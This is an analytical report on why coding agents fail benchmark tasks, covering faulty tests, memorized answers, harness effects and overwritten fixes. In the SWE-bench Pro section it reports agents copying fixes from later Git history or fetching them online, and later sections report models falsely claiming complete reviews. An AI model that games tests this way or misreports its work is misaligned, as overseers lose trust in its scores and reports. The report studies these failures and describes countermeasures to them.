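The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tested several models in the same harness, Terminus 2, which offers only a command line. It also ran some of them in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The table shows the percentages of tasks solved, as reported in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

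| Model | Developer's figure | Terminus 2 | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 50.5 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 37.4 | 52.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 56.7 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 51.4 | Not tested |

GPT-5.4 nano solved almost 15 percentage points more in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2, so a large part of its failure rate depends on the harness. Developers' figures aren't always the higher ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception. The highest score in the table is well below 80.3%, and CAIS has no common-harness result for a model that scores that high.

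On Terminal-Bench, the 2025 models that Zhao and colleagues studied passed 34% of their runs.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

A model can fail an issue without making a mistake. OpenAI took the 138 issues in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and asked at least six engineers to review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these issues, which makes 82:

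| Fault | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular implementation | 49 | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions |
| The tests check something the issue didn't ask for | 26 | The issue describes one fault in a function, but the tests also cover two others |
| Other faults | 7 | |

The first example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A model could fix the reported problem correctly and still fail with an `ImportError` because its function had a different name from the one the test imports. It could pass only by guessing or remembering that name.

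The 82 faulty issues make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't review 362 of the issues. But o3 solved those consistently, so their tests accept at least some patches.

A score of 80.9% leaves about 96 failed issues. If the best model failed all 82 faulty issues, its own mistakes would be the obvious explanation for only about 14 failures. However, models pass some faulty issues. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If the best model also solved 31 of the faulty issues, about 45 of its failures would be on sound ones.

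Failing an issue with a faulty test is poor evidence about the model. The patch may have been right, or the model may have invented a class and would have failed a fair test too.

### Passing from memory

The 31 unlikely passes probably happened because models had seen some of the answers in training. For one Django issue, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

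OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three other models had memorized about each issue, questioning them for up to 15 turns. Every model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some issues. Gemini 3 Flash output the new code and the line numbers when given only an issue's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a fix to astropy, including a comment word for word.

A model that has memorized astropy's classes has less need to guess them, which can hide its tendency to invent. It can't have memorized a company's private code, and Gao and colleagues' review found more hallucinations on such code. A high score on public projects may therefore not carry over to private ones.

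### SWE-bench Pro and fixes copied from history

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks (roughly 219 of 731) are broken.

A user in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that a separate check of the whole set found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers had chosen. The two estimates differ, but "unsolvable" is a stricter standard than "broken".

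If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 75 of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks may be unfair but still possible, or the model may have remembered the answers or found them in the repository.

A Git repository stores a project's past versions, and a careless copy can include versions from after the fix. An agent with a shell can list them and copy the solution. CAIS found runs in which agents did this, and runs in which they fetched the repaired code from the internet. It now moves the original history to a hidden folder, gives the agent a new repository with a single version, and blocks access to GitHub. Epoch AI also removes later versions and network access for its SWE-bench Verified runs.

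The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models copied fixes from the repository's history. An agent that copies a fix from a real file hasn't invented anything, but its pass doesn't show that it could have repaired the bug itself.

Broken tests therefore make models look worse than they are, while memory and copying make them look better. Nobody has measured both effects for the same model, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the published one.

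### Search, read and edit

A failure rate also doesn't show what went wrong. Kim and colleagues compared each of their 16,758 trajectories with the reference patch to find the stage at which the agent went wrong. For each issue, they listed the files and functions that the reference patch changes, on average 1.4 files and 2.1 functions, then checked which files the agent opened (search), which functions it saw (read) and which it changed (edit).

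Each stage gets two scores. If G is the set of items in the reference patch and A the set that the agent reached, then

recall = |G ∩ A| / |G|, precision = |G ∩ A| / |A|

Suppose the reference patch changes two functions, and the agent changes one of them plus three others. Its edit recall is 1/2 and its edit precision is 1/4. A failed run is assigned to the first stage where recall is below 0.5. If recall is at least 0.5 in all three stages, the agent changed the right functions but wrote a wrong patch.

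The table shows where failed runs in the SWE-agent harness went wrong, as percentages. PolyBench Verified is a similar benchmark with issues in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

| Model and benchmark | Search | Read | Edited the wrong functions | Right functions, wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 6.7 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | 41.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 45.5 |
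| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 18.8 | 41.3 | 8.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, PolyBench Verified | 99.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 usually found the bug's location, while the small Qwen3-8B often didn't. On PolyBench, GPT-5 also failed to read the right functions in many runs. The common summary that strong agents fail only after finding the bug therefore holds on SWE-bench Verified but not on PolyBench. Memory of the SWE-bench projects, which models know well, could contribute to the difference, but the study doesn't test this.

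The method assumes that a correct fix changes the same functions as the reference patch. This is usually true. In 93.7% of the 350 issues that at least two models solved, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions. Harder issues may have more varied solutions.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for the harnesses OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of issues, 72–81% of failed patches changed every file that the reference patch changes. On Verified the range seems lower, at about 59–67%.

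In one case studied by Majgaonkar and colleagues, Django returned values of an unexpected type for certain fields with a fixed list of choices. SWE-agent reproduced the bug correctly but then tried to change how Python builds the classes for these choices. Prometheus fixed it by changing how the values turn into text and numbers. The researchers attribute SWE-agent's failure to a misunderstanding of the problem, not to anything it made up.

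### Correct patches that the agent overwrote

Kim and colleagues sorted 914 SWE-agent failures on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had changed the right functions:

| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent kept reworking the code or overwrote a nearly correct fix ("coherence collapse") | 363 | 39.7% |
| It wrote the wrong logic in the right place | 302 | 33.0% |
| It changed the wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
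| It left the fix incomplete | 72 | 7.9% |
| It read the right file but didn't edit it | 16 | 1.8% |

No run that changed the right functions should fall in the third or fifth row. The labels are approximate because a program assigned them by comparing the text of the agent's edits with the reference patch. A second researcher labelled 100 of the runs independently and agreed with the program on 90 when the categories were merged into three.

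In 97 of the runs with coherence collapse, the agent at some point wrote a patch close to the reference patch. In five of those runs, the agent's patch matched the reference except for spacing. All five patches passed the hidden tests when the researchers submitted them, but the agents had later broken them.

Qwen3-32B did this on a Django issue about text fields without a maximum length. Its edit in turn 34 was the correct fix. Fourteen turns later it repeated the change, but replaced a larger block of text and deleted a neighbouring line that text fields need. The model would have solved the issue if it had stopped editing after turn 34.

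A harness could save such fixes by keeping a copy of the code after each edit and returning to the best version. Kim and colleagues present the five recovered patches as proof that this can work, but they identified them with the reference patch and the hidden tests, which an agent doesn't have while it works. The project's existing tests may not help, because they often pass before the bug is fixed. The agent would need to write its own test for the bug, and the harness would have to rely on that test to choose a version. The five recovered runs are also only 0.3% of the 1,607 failures in this setup, although the 25 near-identical patches might add more.

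A second remedy is to tell the agent when it is looking at the right file. With hints based on the reference patch, GPT-5 solved 4.6 percentage points more of the issues. With hints based instead on which files at least three of six other models had opened, its score rose from 66.0% to 69.0%. It solved 39 new issues but failed 24 it had previously solved, so the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

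### Invention, lost context or misjudgement

Some of the evidence on coherence collapse fits the idea that the model loses track of a long context. Repeated reworking was the outcome in 10.5% of the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% of the longest quarter. But reworking code also makes a run longer, so the length may be a result rather than a cause. Overwriting a nearly correct fix was about equally common in short and long runs, at 10–11%, so a full context can't be its main cause.

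Misjudgement is a plausible explanation for many of these failures. Kim and colleagues describe the lost fixes as "overconfident refinement", but their program examined the edits, not why the model made them. In the Django example, Qwen3-32B may have been trying to improve its fix, or it may have lost track of having already made it.

The study doesn't test for invention. Its closest category is "Wrong API Call", with 37 of the 914 failures (4.0%). A run gets this label if the agent calls different methods from those in the reference patch. These methods may well exist but be the wrong choice.

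Runs in the other categories can also involve invention that the label doesn't show. In the astropy run, Gemini made up a parent class. By this scoring, the run would have perfect recall, because Gemini opened `html.py`, saw part of `write()` and edited it. The program would probably class the run as repeated reworking, because Gemini made many edits that didn't resemble the reference patch.

### Small fixes that no agent found

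*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, almost all of which had attempted every issue in SWE-bench Verified. There were 55 issues that no agent solved. Twelve of these need at most ten changed lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that four of the twelve would take less than 15 minutes to fix and the rest up to an hour.

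The best agents found the right file in all twelve cases and edited it in ten. The researchers attribute ten of the twelve failures to poor judgement about where in the program the fix belonged. In another, the agent wrote a correct fix and then abandoned it, and in the last, it did not know enough about the typesetting system TeX. The researchers attribute none of the failures to an invented class, file or result.

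Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, doubles a figure's resolution on high-resolution screens. In one issue, it saved the doubled value with the figure, so each save and load doubled the resolution again. The reference fix changes three lines so that matplotlib stores the original value. Everything the best agent believed about the cause was apparently true, but it changed the wrong part of the program. It tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that handle different kinds of screen.

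Mehtiyev and Assunção don't consider whether faulty tests caused some of these failures. They write that the agents' patches passed the agents' own tests and failed the hidden ones, but this also happens when a hidden test requires a particular implementation. The twelve issues had an average of 2.4 tests for the fix, compared with 1.2 for similar issues that every agent solved. OpenAI's audit concentrated on often-failed issues like these, so some of the failures attributed to "poor judgement" may be due to faulty tests.

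### Why failed runs are longer

A long run doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is going in circles. Each of the 19 agents took more turns when it failed than when it succeeded, by 14% to 112% on average. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same issue, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 turns against 39.6 for the failed ones. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 issues that some agents solved and others didn't.

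An invented example shows how both results can be right:

| | Easy issue | Medium issue | Hard issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 22 turns, solved | 44 turns, solved | 66 turns, failed |
| Weaker agent | 18 turns, solved | 36 turns, failed | 54 turns, failed |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones because hard issues take longer and the agent is more likely to fail on them. But on the medium issue, the only one with both a success and a failure, the successful run is longer.

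The same effect probably explains part of the difference in run length in the StateMirror data, where most of the failed runs came from issues that had no successful run to compare with. Those issues were probably harder.

Comparing runs on the same issue doesn't prove that more turns help, because the runs come from different agents, and stronger models may work in smaller steps. Still, a high turn count alone is a poor reason for a user to stop an agent.

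### Reading before editing

The order of an agent's actions was a better indicator of success than the number of actions. Agents that made their first edit later solved more issues (a correlation of 0.68, on a scale from −1 to 1), and agents that spent more of their first ten turns editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of their turns testing also solved more issues, though this correlation was weaker (0.50).

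On a Django issue with a one-line fix, Claude Sonnet 4 took 37 turns and GPT-4 took 36 in the same harness. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested it several times. GPT-4 found the correct file but edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

These habits would help prevent invention, since an agent that reads a class definition first has less to guess. But the study didn't count guesses, and the correlations are based on only 19 agents. Stronger models read more and reason better, so reading may reflect ability as much as it causes success. One agent solved 78% of the issues while spending only 0.1% of its turns on testing.

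Instructions seem to change a strong model's results only a little. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 66.6% of issues in SWE-agent, which has about 350 characters of instructions, and 70.4% in OpenHands, which has 5,602 characters, including a full workflow. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 19.4 points from the same change of harness. The agents also followed much the same routine on easy and hard issues, so they weren't doing extra reading on the issues they knew less about.

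### Which studies count invention

Several of the studies on coding agents give a percentage that looks like a rate of invention, but they measure different things:

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Decisive errors based on a false premise | 30.7% of failed terminal runs |
| Shan and colleagues | Runs with at least one hallucinated call | 46.6% of failed runs, 32.3% of successful ones |
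| Tang and colleagues | False reports among problems that developers objected to | 22.58% of episodes |
| Kim and colleagues | Calls to different methods from those in the reference patch | 4.0% of 914 failures |
| Mehtiyev and Assunção | Causes of failure on 12 small issues | No case classed as invention |

These percentages can't be added together, because some are shares of failed runs, others are shares of complaints, and a single run can appear in several rows. For example, an agent might import a missing module, rework its code for 20 turns and then claim that the tests pass. Shan's annotators would count the import, Kim's program would count the reworking, and a developer in Tang's study might object only to the claim. Zhao's broader figure for epistemic errors, 57.9%, doesn't measure the rate of invention either, because it also includes forgotten requirements and misread output.

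The same failure can involve both lost context and invention. *The Working Set Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an agent that can't find a configuration value and silently makes one up. The post introduces a paper by Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues that compares an agent's context to a computer's memory, where the right data has to be loaded at the right time. One study might classify the made-up value as missing context and another as hallucination.

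Frequency is also different from cause. Shan's data allow a rough estimate of how many failures the hallucinated calls could explain:

| | Failed | Successful | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a hallucinated call | 1,659 | 271 | 86% |
| Runs without one | 1,901 | 567 | 77% |

If the calls were the only reason for the difference, then without them the first group would also have failed 77% of the time, and about 170 more of its runs would have succeeded. That is only 5% of all 3,560 failures, even though nearly half of the failed runs contained such a call. The real effect could be smaller, given how long the failed runs were, but the estimate leaves out false beliefs that caused no immediate error.

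### What can be said about current models

Zhao's 30.7% is the most useful figure for 2025 models because it counts only mistakes that decided a run's outcome. A reasonable estimate is that a false premise decided about three in ten failures on terminal tasks. The share for invention alone could be lower or higher, since false premises and inventions only partly overlap.

None of these studies asked annotators whether invention was the decisive cause of failed bug fixes. The 5% estimate and Kim's small category suggest that nonexistent names alone cause few failures. False beliefs like Gemini's could cause many more, but nobody has counted them. The evidence on 2025 models is consistent with invention causing anywhere from a few percent to about 30% of failures.

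The evidence doesn't support any such range for the strongest models of late 2026. In Smyth and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol falsely claimed complete reviews in about a third of their runs, so these models still invent things. But a false report at the end of a run doesn't show why the work failed. The rate of invention could also have fallen faster or more slowly than the failure rate.

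SWE-bench Verified no longer has enough failures to show how many are due to invention. If the model that scored 80.9% failed between 14 and 45 sound issues, and a false premise caused 30% of those failures, invention would account for about 4 to 14 of the 500 issues. A few faulty tests or remembered answers could change that result completely.

Repeated runs also can't show how many failures are due to invention. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses had the same outcome on 93% of issues. Given their success rates, chance alone would produce about 67% agreement. Failures therefore tend to recur on the same issues, but the cause could be a repeated invention, a lack of ability, or a broken test that no agent can pass.

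A better measurement would start with failed runs on issues whose tests engineers have checked. Annotators would mark each false assumption in the agent's output, and the researchers would replay the run from just before that point with the correct fact, such as the real name of a parent class, added to the context. A second set of replays would instead add a true but irrelevant fact of the same length. If many more runs succeeded with the correct fact than with the irrelevant one, the difference would show how many failures invention had caused.
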